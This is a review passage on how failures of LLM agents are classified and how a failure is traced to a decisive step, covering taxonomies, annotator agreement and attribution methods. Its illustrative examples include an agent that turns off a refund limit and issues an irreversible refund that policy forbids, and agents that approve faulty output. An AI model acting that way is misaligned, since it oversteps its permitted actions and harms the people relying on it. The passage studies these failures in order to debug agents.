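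Kappa measures how far annotators agree, not whether their labels are right. If Ann and Ben share a misunderstanding, they can mislabel every run and still get a kappa of 1.

### MAST: 14 ways for a team of agents to fail

Most papers that propose later taxonomies compare them with MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 transcripts from seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They open-coded 150 of the transcripts to derive MAST's 14 failure modes, which fall into three categories. The shares in the table come from the paper's October 2025 revision and differ from those in earlier versions.

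| Category | Share of failures | Examples of modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent disobeys the task's instructions, repeats finished steps or doesn't know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent ignores a colleague's input or proceeds without asking for a clarification it needs |
| Task verification | 23.5% | An agent approves faulty output or ends the work too early |

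The human annotators agreed with each other at a κ of 0.88. A language model labelled transcripts using the same definitions, and its labels matched the humans' at a κ of 0.77, which made it practical to label the whole collection. Agreement was 0.79 on systems that were not used to build the taxonomy.

These figures are high, but the category names suggest causes that the labels can't establish. "System design" sounds like a cause, but the category includes repeating a finished step, which is a behavior. The agent may repeat the step because its harness dropped part of the conversation or because its model is weak. The 44.2% therefore doesn't mean that better design would prevent 44.2% of the failures.

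Cemri, Pan and colleagues tested this more directly by changing two systems. The first, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents as executives, programmers and reviewers. It originally completed 25.0% of a set of programming tasks. Clearer prompts about each agent's role raised this to 34.4%, and a new workflow, in which the agents repeat their reviews until a senior agent is satisfied, raised it to 40.6%. These percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, so the whole gain may be only five tasks. The second system is a team of agents that solves mathematics problems with the AG2 framework. With GPT-4, a better prompt improved its accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but a new workflow made almost no difference.

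Some of the gain in ChatDev probably came from fixing problems that MAST describes. But more than half of the tasks still failed. The experiment also doesn't show that the researchers needed the taxonomy to think of these changes, since a developer who had read a few dozen ChatDev transcripts might have made them too.

### Failure modes in successful runs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues also found that some of their failure modes are common in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives figures comparing successful and failed runs of agents that carry out investigations, with both sets labeled using MAST. Incorrect verification, in which an agent approves wrong output, was the mode that best distinguished failed runs from successful ones.

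| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained this failure mode. If the model failed half of its tasks, there would be a 65% chance that a run with this label had failed, which is not much better than the 50% chance for a run picked at random. For Gemini-3-Flash, the chance would be 83%. The other modes separated failed runs from successful ones less well.

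An agent can approve a wrong intermediate result and correct it later, or make a mistake that doesn't affect the final answer. Such mistakes may still be worth fixing, since they could make a different task fail. But a tester who labels only failed runs can't tell whether a failure mode contributes to failure or is just as common in successful runs. Labelling a sample of successful runs too would let the tester compare how often the mode occurs in each.

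### Later taxonomies and their agreement

Newer taxonomies cover more kinds of agents and often draw finer distinctions. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 54 benchmarks and used 12 failure modes to label the failures of leading models on hard tasks. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote a separate list of modes for each of six tasks, including text adventures, shopping and travel planning. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) defines 45 failure patterns in agents that do research and groups them under a few broad root causes.

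| Taxonomy | Categories | Annotators compared | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri, Pan and colleagues | 14 | Human experts | 0.88 |
| Li and colleagues, GitHub records | 65 | Two people | 0.65 |
| Shi and colleagues | 12 | Two people | 0.66 |
| Shi and colleagues | 12 | A model and the human labels | 0.51 |
| *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | 45 | A model with full evidence and human experts | 0.75 |
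| Huang, Cheng and colleagues | 4 to 15, depending on the task | Two models | 0.23 to 0.64 |

MAST's 0.88 stands out, but these figures can't be used to rank the taxonomies because the researchers labelled different runs and measured agreement at different stages of the work.

When agreement is measured matters, because annotators learn to agree. In their pilot, Li and colleagues measured a κ of about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and inconsistent readings of the finer categories. They rewrote the definitions and boundary rules before the main round. A second annotator, who trained on separate examples and could not see the earlier labels, then reached a κ between 0.61 and 0.79, depending on the kind of label and the source of the records.

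In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) measured agreement repeatedly as two doctoral students labelled bugs in agent software. The students agreed only slightly at first and moderately after 30% of the data. They discussed their disagreements after every round, over hundreds of cases, and finished with agreement scores between 0.93 and 1.00. Someone using the written definitions for the first time, without those discussions, would probably score lower, and that score matters more for a published taxonomy.

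Average agreement across all categories can also hide categories where agreement is low. In the study by Shi and colleagues, six of the 12 modes had a κ below 0.5. The researchers sensibly merged those six into "Others" before reporting results, but that means only half of the list was reliable enough to use. They then had the model label 6,028 transcripts. A sample that large reduces random error, but it doesn't correct any tendency the model may have to overuse a label.

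The low κ figures in *BenchTrace* may still overstate how far the models agreed. Huang, Cheng and colleagues calculated κ only for failures that both models had placed at roughly the same steps and judged serious enough to matter, and the models often disagreed on those points. On BabyAI, a navigation game with nine failure modes, κ was 0.23. The researchers attribute this to BabyAI's more complex list of modes, but the length of the list can't be the whole explanation, because ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, had 15 modes and a κ of 0.53. Human experts settled the conflicts for the final dataset.

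### Broad categories are easier to agree on

Annotators usually agree more on broad categories than on narrow ones. On 50 runs, the model in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* had a κ of 0.75 with human experts on the 45 patterns and 0.83 on the broad root causes. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) reports a similar difference for failures caused by skills, which are packaged instructions an agent can load. Its tool matched the human label on 93.6% of high-level categories and 88.8% of exact subcategories. When a skill made an agent slow or expensive, the tool matched the human choice among labels such as excessive exploration and excessive verification only 68.4% of the time.

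Coarser categories therefore improve agreement but omit detail that a developer needs. Annotators would probably agree on ProbeAgent's broad category "incomplete", for example, but it covers failures that need different repairs.

The evidence available to the annotator affected agreement more than how fine the categories were. In the AutoResearch study, a model that read only the transcript, in a single pass, had a κ of 0.53 for the patterns and 0.62 for the root causes. The model that did better could examine more evidence and followed structured criteria. Because both the evidence and the criteria differed, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

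### One list for all agents, or one for each

A failure taxonomy written for one kind of agent often fits another badly. Li and colleagues matched their 65 failure types to MAST's 14 modes and found that 63% of their GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. Many of these failures involved tools, outside services or the software around the agent. The researchers also inspected 50 failures individually and judged that 39 did not fit MAST, compared with 33 when they matched by type. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50, so it can be unclear whether a taxonomy covers a given failure.

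*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams in which each agent keeps its information private. Some of MAST's modes, such as losing the conversation history, assume a shared process and can't arise there. Other failures are specific to such teams; for example, an agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs.

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, some of whom also worked on MAST, now generate a separate taxonomy for each system. Their tool, AdaMAST, uses language models to read a system's transcripts and propose categories. It sorts these into three fixed groups according to what a developer would change: the harness, a particular agent's role, or the system's knowledge of the subject. Four model annotators then label five new transcripts. If their average κ on the three groups is below 0.75, the tool merges, adds or redefines categories and tries again,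 for up to five rounds.

AdaMAST therefore edits its list of categories to reach a target level of agreement. Merging two categories that annotators confuse will raise κ whether or not the categories describe the same weakness. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues acknowledge that passing this test shows only that annotators can apply the categories consistently. They check correctness separately using TRAIL, a collection of transcripts that experts had labelled with a handwritten list of errors. Model annotators that used AdaMAST's categories matched the experts' broad labels with a κ of 0.68, compared with 0.52 when they used TRAIL's own list.

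The lists of failure categories that AdaMAST produced for six domains had little in common. For an average pair of domains, only 14% of the categories in the two lists appeared in both. Some of the differences are clearly real. An agent that solves competition programming problems may commit to the wrong type of algorithm, a mistake that doesn't apply to customer service. But wording could account for some of the differences, because a model that writes each list from scratch may describe the same mistake in two ways.

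AdaMAST's practical benefit over MAST looks small so far. On a set of 50 software repair tasks, an agent that checked its own work against AdaMAST's categories solved 70%, compared with 68% for MAST and 60% for free-form self-criticism. The difference between AdaMAST and MAST is a single task. Giving each system its own list of categories also makes agents harder to compare, since only the three broad groups are the same for every system.

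### Deciding whose failure it is

A tool call may fail because the agent supplied a wrong value or because the outside service was down, so Li and colleagues record the source of each failure separately from its type. Their largest group contained 771 GitHub failures that occurred while an agent was carrying out actions, including many failed tool calls. They attributed 61% of these to conditions outside the agent and 39% to the agent.

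The fixes give this distinction some support. The researchers examined 50 of these failures and found a visible fix for 17. Developers fixed all ten problems labeled as outside the agent with changes outside it, but fixed only four of the seven labeled as agent problems with changes to the agent. The other three needed changes to configuration, framework or documentation. With so few cases, the result is only suggestive, and the annotators may have seen the fix when they chose the label.

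The task itself may also be at fault. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang asked annotators whether a coding agent's failure reflected a limitation of the agent or a defect in the task, such as ambiguous instructions, an unreliable test or a broken environment. The human annotators reached a κ of 0.929. Another version of the paper, with 158 cases from two benchmarks, reports a figure above 0.84. Both are higher than most figures for detailed failure modes, probably because the question is broader and a reader can check the task as well as the transcript.

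Hu and colleagues then built AutoTriage, which uses a language model to investigate failures. They tried three models, each with three levels of access. A model could read only the text, explore the files, or run code and tests in a sandbox, which is an isolated copy of the environment. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox, reached a κ of 0.833 against the human labels. Running code helped some models more than others.

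The weaker models tended to attribute the agent's failures to faulty tasks, with plausible explanations that missed the real cause. This error does more damage than random mistakes, because a tester who trusted such a model would discard real failures as faulty tests and undercount the agent's weaknesses. If developers also used the failures to train the agent, it would not learn from the discarded ones.

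However, blaming the task is often correct. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. After they fixed the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, though the ranking hardly changed. Shi and colleagues rejected about a third of their hardest candidate tasks as broken. In one benchmark, a program that translated code correctly and safely could still fail because it didn't use the exact interface of the reference solution. Broken tasks are concentrated among the hardest because no agent can solve them, so an automated search for failures is likely to find a disproportionate number of them.

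An annotator can correctly blame the task without knowing what is wrong with it. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* takes defects that benchmark authors had acknowledged and asks models to find them in the original tasks. Models' success rates were up to 54 percentage points higher when every task they called defective counted as a success than when they also had to name the right defect. A test that checks only the broad label can therefore make an annotator look much more reliable than it is.

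Telling whether a failure mode comes from the harness or the model requires comparing runs across different combinations of the two. The AutoResearch study ran each of its 100 tasks with eight such combinations. A failure mode that follows a model from one harness to another more likely comes from the model, while one that appears with several models in one harness more likely comes from the harness. This comparison can show tendencies across many runs, but it can't settle which of the two caused a particular failure.

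### Bugs that developers put there

Islam and colleagues collected 1,268 posts and pieces of code from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums in which developers described or fixed bugs in agents they were building. For each bug, annotators recorded its type, root cause, effect and the component where it began. The annotators could usually consult an accepted answer or a later fix, which gave them better evidence of the cause than a transcript would.

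On Stack Overflow, 57.1% of the bugs began in the agent's core, and most of the rest began in other components such as tools, planning and memory. Logic bugs were the most common type, at 22.6%, followed by problems with outside libraries and services, at 18.8%. About 61% of the bugs made the program crash, whereas in MAST the program usually runs but the agents misbehave. This difference is partly due to the sources, because developers ask for help when their program stops with an error message but may never notice an agent that approves bad work.

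The effects only roughly indicated which component was at fault. When an agent looped endlessly, the bug was in its planning component two thirds of the time. When an agent forgot the conversation, the bug was in its memory component 53% of the time.

Knowing the solution made automatic bug labels much more accurate. Islam and colleagues built an agent that labels bugs and tested it on the Hugging Face posts. It matched 39.4% of the human annotations when it saw only the original question, and 59.3% when it also saw the replies that solved the problem. An annotator reading a failed transcript normally doesn't have the solution, as in the question-only test.

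### Comparing shares and counting weaknesses

Taxonomies are most useful for comparing what share of each agent's failures falls into each category. If the same annotators label two agents' runs on the same tasks, and incorrect verification makes up 30% of one agent's failures and 10% of the other's, the first agent's developer knows to look at verification. The comparison is still fairly reliable when the labels are imperfect, as long as the annotators make the same mistakes with both agents.

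The shares of different failure types can't be compared reliably when the failures come from different sources. In Li and colleagues' data, faults in outside tools and services accounted for 26.3% of the GitHub failures but only 2.8% of those in research papers. Planning failures accounted for 0.7% on GitHub and 8.1% in the papers. Li and colleagues warn that these differences may reflect which failures are visible in each source and don't show how often agents fail in each way. For example, planning mistakes may be underreported on GitHub because they leave no error message.

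The number of categories an agent's failures fall into is a poor guide to the number of weaknesses it has. An agent with failures in ten of MAST's 14 modes could have more or fewer than ten weaknesses. "Disobeys the task's instructions" could cover an unclear prompt, a conversation too long for the model to follow and a harness that cuts off the end of the instructions, each of which needs its own repair. One weakness can also spread over several categories. Annotators could disagree about whether the report-writing agent that never saves its file ended the work too early or failed to check its output, yet agree on the repair.

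Annotators can agree on how to label a failure and still be wrong about its cause, because people who read the same transcript can all miss the same thing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a taxonomy of 41 failure modes, on which the best automatic judge reached a κ of 0.76 against human labels. It treats this as strong evidence that others could reproduce the labels, but not that the labels identify the cause.

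In the ShortsMaker application, for example, one setting keeps the director from ending the session. Careful readers of its transcript would probably all agree on the MAST mode for an agent that doesn't know when to stop, but rewriting the director's instructions would not fix the failure. A reader who had seen the configuration might suspect the setting, and could confirm the suspicion by changing it and running the application again.

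## What it means for one step to cause a failure

A category such as "incorrect verification" describes what went wrong in a run but not where. Researchers who attribute a failure to a single step usually call that step the decisive step. They define the term in several ways, so which step counts as decisive in a given run can depend on the definition.

Suppose an agent is handling a refund request. At step 3, it opens an outdated refund policy. At step 8, it skips a check that would have shown the policy was outdated. At step 9, it issues an irreversible refund that the current policy forbids. If the agent continues unchanged from step 3, it succeeds in 10% of reruns, because it sometimes does the check. Correcting step 3 raises the success rate to 80%, and correcting only step 8 raises it to 75%.

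| Definition of the decisive step | Answer for the refund run |
|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction would turn failure into success | 3 |
| Earliest step after which every continuation fails | 9 |
| Step where someone responsible for catching the error missed it | 8 |
| Step with the largest drop in the chance of success | 3 or 8, depending on the agent's habits |
| All steps that contributed to the failure | A set, such as 3, 8 and 9 |

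### The earliest correction that works

The first definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 annotated failures of multi-agent systems. A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, while leaving every earlier step unchanged, would turn the failure into a success. Several mistakes can meet this test, so the earliest one counts:

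t* = min {t : correcting the mistake at step t turns failure into success}

In the refund run, opening the right policy, doing the check or refusing the refund could each save the run, so t* is 3.

This definition treats the result of a correction as certain, but correcting step 3 works only 80% of the time. The definition therefore needs a minimum success rate, and if that were 90%, the refund run would have no decisive step. Zhang and colleagues also say that the actions after the correction are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this is meant literally, it removes all the later mistakes too. Correcting the first mistake would then always lead to success, so the first mistake would always be decisive, even if it did no harm.

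### The point of no return

For their benchmark TraceElephant, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the decisive step as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = min {t : Ω(T≤t ⊕ T′) = 0 for every T′ in C(T≤t)}

T≤t is the run up to and including step t, and C(T≤t) is the set of feasible ways to continue it. The symbol ⊕ joins the two parts, and Ω is 1 if the complete run succeeds and 0 if it fails. In the refund run, t* is 9, because the agent could still refuse the refund until then.

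A single successful rerun shows that a run hasn't reached this point, but no number of failed reruns can prove that it has. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore use a threshold. They restarted coding agents from intermediate steps of failed runs, and they define the point of no return as the first step where they can be 95% confident that the chance of success is at most 15%, provided the same holds at every later step. With enough reruns, this method would place the refund run's point of no return at step 3, where the chance of success falls to 10%.

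Chen and colleagues add a rule that attributes the failure to a later verifier's step if the verifier was responsible for catching the mistake and missed it. Under this rule, step 8 would be decisive if the check was an explicit part of the agent's job. The rule and the formula agree only when nothing after the missed check could have prevented the failure. They disagree here because the agent could still have stopped before paying.

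### The largest drop in the chance of success

Shen and colleagues define the decisive step itself by probability. V(hₜ) is the chance that the agent succeeds if it continues from its history after step t. The drop at step t is

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

and the decisive step is the one with the largest drop.

To apply this to the refund run, suppose the agent opens the outdated policy half the time. Its chance of success before step 3 is then 45%, the average of 80% and 10%. Suppose also that the chance stays at 10% until step 8, when the agent skips the check and the chance falls to 2%.

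| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Drop | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45% | 10% | 35 points | 78% |
| 8 | 10% | 2% | 8 points | 18% |
| 9 | 2% | 0% | 2 points | 4% |

The shares always add up to 100%, so this method can divide responsibility among several steps. A negative share marks a step where the agent partly recovered.

But which step is decisive depends on how often the agent makes each mistake. If the agent opened the outdated policy 19 times out of 20, its chance of success before step 3 would be only 13.5%. The drop at step 3 would shrink to 3.5 points and step 8 would become decisive, even though the transcript would be the same. A mistake the agent always makes causes no drop, but it may be the one most worth fixing.

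Measuring the effect of a correction avoids this problem. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) replaces one action, lets the agent continue, and subtracts the success rate with the original action from the success rate with the replacement. The gain is 80 − 10 = 70 points for step 3 and 75 − 2 = 73 points for step 8. Correcting step 8 therefore has a slightly larger effect, even though correcting step 3 gives the higher success rate.

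The definitions also identify different steps in real runs. Across 47 failed runs of a coding agent, Shen and colleagues found that the point of no return came a median of six steps after the largest drop. The largest drop often came at a step that looked harmless. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the program. When the run was restarted from before the search, 9 of 32 attempts succeeded, compared with none of 32 when it was restarted from after the search.

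### Failures without a single decisive step

In 30 of those 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss. Shen and colleagues call this pattern erosion, and they found it in 40 of 60 failed runs of a weaker agent. Some of the erosion may come from their method, since a restarted run had only as many steps left as the original. In the main experiment, 31% of the restarted runs used up their remaining steps. But when they gave ten of the runs a full allowance of steps, eight kept the same classification, so the step limit probably doesn't explain most of the erosion.

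One alternative is to name a set of steps. *CausalFlow* counts a step as responsible if any of several proposed replacements leads to success, so steps 3, 8 and 9 of the refund run could all qualify. Steps can also enter the set by luck. The agent still succeeds 10% of the time after step 3, so three replacements at step 5 that make no difference, each run once, would have a 27% chance of producing at least one success.

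*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu et al., 2026) counts a step as a cause of failure if it contains a hallucination, makes a wrong tool call or fails to handle a tool error, provided that the agent doesn't correct the error later and the error contributes to the failure. The definition doesn't require that correcting the step would have saved the run, so it allows for several errors that build on one another. But annotators must judge what "contributes" means, and a skipped check doesn't clearly fit any of the three kinds of error.

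### When the agent simply stops

Some failed runs contain no step that made success impossible. The report-writing agent that totals invoices but never saves the file could have saved it at any time before it stopped. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) calls such failures omissions. They made up most of the failures in the paper's customer-service tests, where replay confirmed a decisive step in only about one failure in nine.

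For omissions, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up, which is either the step where it handed the task to a person or the last step where it used a tool. They acknowledge that this is a convention. In the invoice run, the last tool use might be the calculation, so the label could fall on a step the agent did correctly.

The other definitions don't help much. The formula from Chen and colleagues would pick the final step, because a finished run has no successful continuation, but we already know the agent stopped there. The largest drop in the chance of success would also come at the final step if the agent usually remembers to save. If it nearly always forgets, its chance of success is low from the start and barely drops.

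### Two errors that are harmful only together

Suppose an agent enters a refund of €900 instead of €90 at step 4, and at step 6 it turns off a limit that would have blocked any refund above €100. Either error alone would be harmless. If a tester corrects only one error, the failure disappears, so each error seems fully responsible and the total blame is 200%. If the tester instead adds only one error to a run that had neither, there is no failure, so neither error seems responsible.

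The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, resolves this by adding the errors in every possible order and crediting each error with the average change it makes to the failure rate.

| Order of adding the errors | Credit to step 4 | Credit to step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4, then step 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Step 6, then step 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shah (2026) tested this method in *Causal Agent Replay* on a simulated three-step run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those two steps and almost nothing to the third. The total was about 0.91 rather than 1 because both steps would still have gone wrong by chance 9% of the time. A 40-step run has more than a trillion combinations of steps, so Shah estimates the values from a random sample of orders of the steps.

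Equal credit doesn't show how many errors must be corrected to prevent a failure. If either error could cause the failure alone, the first one added would get all the credit in each order, and the averages would again be 0.5 and 0.5. But preventing that failure would take two corrections, whereas one is enough to prevent the €900 refund.

### A bad instruction, badly carried out

In one Who&When failure, an orchestrator (the agent that directs the others) told a web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist. Instead of reporting the problem, the browsing agent clicked something unrelated. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that both agents failed and that blaming either one alone would be inappropriate.

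The earliest-correction rule assigns the failure to the orchestrator if a better instruction would have prevented it. The rule about roles could assign it to the browsing agent instead, if that agent's job included reporting impossible instructions. The point of no return might be at neither step, because this was only the second of the team's four separate attempts at the task.

Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 Who&When labels and considered 14 uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had made several attempts, each of which could contain its own decisive error. In five, it was unclear which agent was responsible, and in seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. The original annotators had also been unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

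### Three experts and 289 logs

Most definitions of a decisive step refer to what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. But annotators often choose the step by reading the transcript, without rerunning the agent with that step corrected, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) note in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They have to imagine how the run would have continued, and different annotators may imagine different outcomes.

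*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) measures this disagreement with a benchmark called MP-Bench. Three experts independently read 289 logs of multi-agent runs. They could mark any number of steps as having led to the failure, and gave a reason and a better action for each. The researchers deliberately didn't tell the experts what a correct strategy would look like.

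| Experts who marked the step | Share of all marked steps |
|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| One | 56.1% |

Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of how to do the task. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another might accept an attempt to solve it with code. Some could also have come from carelessness or from one expert being stricter than another. Asking each expert to label some of the logs twice would help separate these explanations.

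A shared definition may also reduce disagreement. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators a single definition and complete records of what each agent had seen. Before any discussion, the annotators' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.64 for which step caused the failure and 0.72 for which agent did. The two studies used different runs and measures, so comparing them can't establish how much the definition helped.

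In and colleagues propose a ranked list of steps instead of a single label. Steps that all three experts marked come first, then those that two marked, then those that one marked. A language model combines the experts' reasons and suggested actions for each step. Developers would start at the top and could see why the experts disagreed about the rest.

This keeps information that a single label would lose, but agreement isn't evidence of cause. In the refund run, all three experts might mark the forbidden payment at step 9 because it is easy to see, while only one notices the date on the policy at step 3. The payment would then rank above the policy date, and the developer would look at it first.

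### One workable place to intervene

Labeling a single step can still be useful even if other steps would have been equally good choices. A developer who wants to repair a failed run needs only one step where a change would fix it. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips reading a policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund could repair the run, and they accept either step as the answer.

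One of their test runs supports this argument but also shows its limits. The agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Several models proposed a better email at that step, and the agent succeeded in all five reruns. Two other models had it look up an order at step 34 instead, and three of five reruns succeeded. But another model changed a refund at step 42, and all five reruns failed, although three of five had succeeded with the original refund. Several steps can therefore be good places to intervene, but a plausible suggestion can also make failure more likely.

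Canale and Soulis accept that an effective intervention isn't always the root cause. Refusing the payment at step 9 would prevent one refund, but the outdated policy would still be in place for the next customer.

The choice of definition also affects how many weaknesses a tester counts. Suppose a search finds forty failures like the refund run. If annotators mark step 3 as decisive in half and step 8 in the other half, a tester who groups failures by decisive step will count two weaknesses, one for outdated policies and one for skipped checks. If the annotators always choose the point of no return, all forty will be in one group, but that group will also include forbidden refunds that have nothing to do with an outdated policy.

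## Finding the responsible step from the transcript

Most attribution methods look for the decisive step by reading the transcript, without changing anything in the run. Researchers usually test them on Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. A program assembled 126 of these systems, which account for one failure each, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 failures come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and those runs average about 52 steps.

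When Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When in 2025, their best method for naming the responsible agent was 53.5% accurate, and a different method was best at naming the step, at 14.2%. Each figure matches that method's average over the short and long runs, with and without the task's correct answer.

### Three ways to ask a language model

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the mistake in a transcript. The model can read the whole transcript and name a step. It can read one step at a time and stop at the first one it considers a mistake. Or it can decide which half of the transcript contains the mistake, then repeat this with that half until one step remains.

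*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists these results for GPT-4o when it was also given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

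A random guess would find the responsible step about 12% of the time in the short runs and 4% in the long ones, so reading the whole transcript was hardly better than guessing. One reason is that harmless steps can look worse than the real mistake. In an example from Ge and colleagues, a team of agents had to find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper. An agent searched the web with an inaccurate description at step 3 and repeated the mistake at step 21. The model picked a step in between, where another agent had tried to read a file and got a "file not found" error.

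Reading step by step avoids some of this distraction, but a single false alarm ends the search. In the long runs, the labelled step comes after about 15 others on average. If the model wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, it has only a 46% chance of reaching it. Halving also fails after one wrong decision. A 64-step transcript takes six decisions, and a model that makes each one correctly 80% of the time will get all six right only 26% of the time.

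Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models on part of Who&When.

| Model | Step, short runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |

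The percentages are consistent with a test of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 leads by one run on the long ones. Claude Opus 5 also named the right agent in 82% of the long runs. But the best models fail to identify the responsible step in about half of the short runs and most of the long ones.

### Comparing failed and successful repeats

Software testers have long used spectrum analysis to find faults in ordinary programs. They run many tests, record which parts of the program each test uses, and suspect the parts that appear mostly in failed tests. Ge and colleagues adapted this idea for agents in a tool called FAMAS, which repeats the failed task 20 times unchanged and looks for actions that are associated with failure.

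A language model first converts each log into a list of records, each consisting of an agent, its action and the result. It then merges records that mean the same thing, since two searches may differ only in wording. FAMAS scores each action in the original failed run with this formula:

score = K × α × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

K measures how closely the action goes with failure:

K = ½ × [F / (all failed runs) + F / (F + S)]

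F is the number of failed runs that contain the action, and S is the number of successful runs that contain it. Suppose there are three failed runs, including the original, and two successful ones.

| Action | Failed runs with it | Successful runs with it | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with the wrong description | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Make a plan | 3 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Open a missing file | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

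The bad search ranks first because it appears in every failed run and no successful one. Opening the missing file ranks last because two of the runs failed without that step.

The other factors adjust for how often agents act. β is the share of the agent's actions that are of this kind, and γ is the share of the agent's runs in which the action appears. α depends on f, the number of times the action occurs in the original failed run:

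α = 1 + log(f) / log(1/λ)

Ge and colleagues set λ to 0.9. FAMAS also uses λ to give less weight in F and S to runs that repeat the action.

With this setting, α is 1 for an action that occurs once and 7.6 for an action that occurs twice, so repetition can outweigh the other factors. An action that occurs once can't score above 4, because K is at most 1 and the last two factors are at most 2 each. If the agents in the example made a plan twice in the original run and once in each of the others, planning would score at least 6 and rank above any mistake that occurred only once, however strongly that mistake correlated with failure.

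This preference for repeated actions probably helps when agents keep making the same mistake. On the long runs, FAMAS identified the right action 41% of the time, compared with 24% for a version that used a standard formula much like K alone. On the short runs, FAMAS scored 24% and the other version scored 20%. These scores aren't quite comparable with those of other methods, because FAMAS merges equivalent actions and one correct answer can cover several steps.

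The method also needs some of the repeats to succeed. If an agent fails every time, K only measures how often an action appears, and a harmless routine looks as suspicious as a mistake the agent always makes. Finally, FAMAS is slow, averaging 105 minutes per failure.

### Learning from labelled failures

Researchers can train a model for attribution instead of using a general-purpose one. Training requires many failures with known decisive steps, and human labels are expensive. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes two ways to produce labels automatically. The first inserts a fault into a successful run, and if the run then fails, the fault becomes the label. The second tries corrections at different steps of a failed run to find the decisive one.

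The researchers applied both methods to runs from six multi-agent frameworks and obtained more than 2,000 labelled failures. They used these failures to train an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. On Who&When, it outperformed much larger models of its time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18.18%.

Zheng and colleagues found that small models may hold more information about the decisive step than their answers show. They recorded the numbers inside seven open models, with up to 7 billion parameters, as each model processed a transcript. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses these numbers to score each step. With ordinary prompts, Qwen 7B identified the right step in at most 14% of the short runs, while a probe on the same model identified it in 48%.

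The researchers also tried to get this information into the model's answer. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, tended to focus on the faulty step, while others strongly influenced which step number the model wrote. In a method they call grafting, the researchers passed the step identified by the first group to the second. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on the short runs to 30%. Grafting needs no labels to analyse a new transcript, but the researchers used labelled failures to choose the first group of heads.

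### Learning without step labels

OAT, a method from Yeh and colleagues, learns from about 100 successful runs and needs no step labels. It uses a language model to turn each step into an embedding and learns how the embeddings usually change as a run proceeds. In a failed run, it flags the steps that differ most from its predictions.

OAT was trained on a single agent's tool-use tasks and then tested on Who&When, which has different tasks and uses teams of agents. Its three highest-scoring steps included the step labelled as responsible 45% of the time, compared with about 29% for three random steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when limited to one step, OAT was right in 17% of the short runs and 10% of the long ones.

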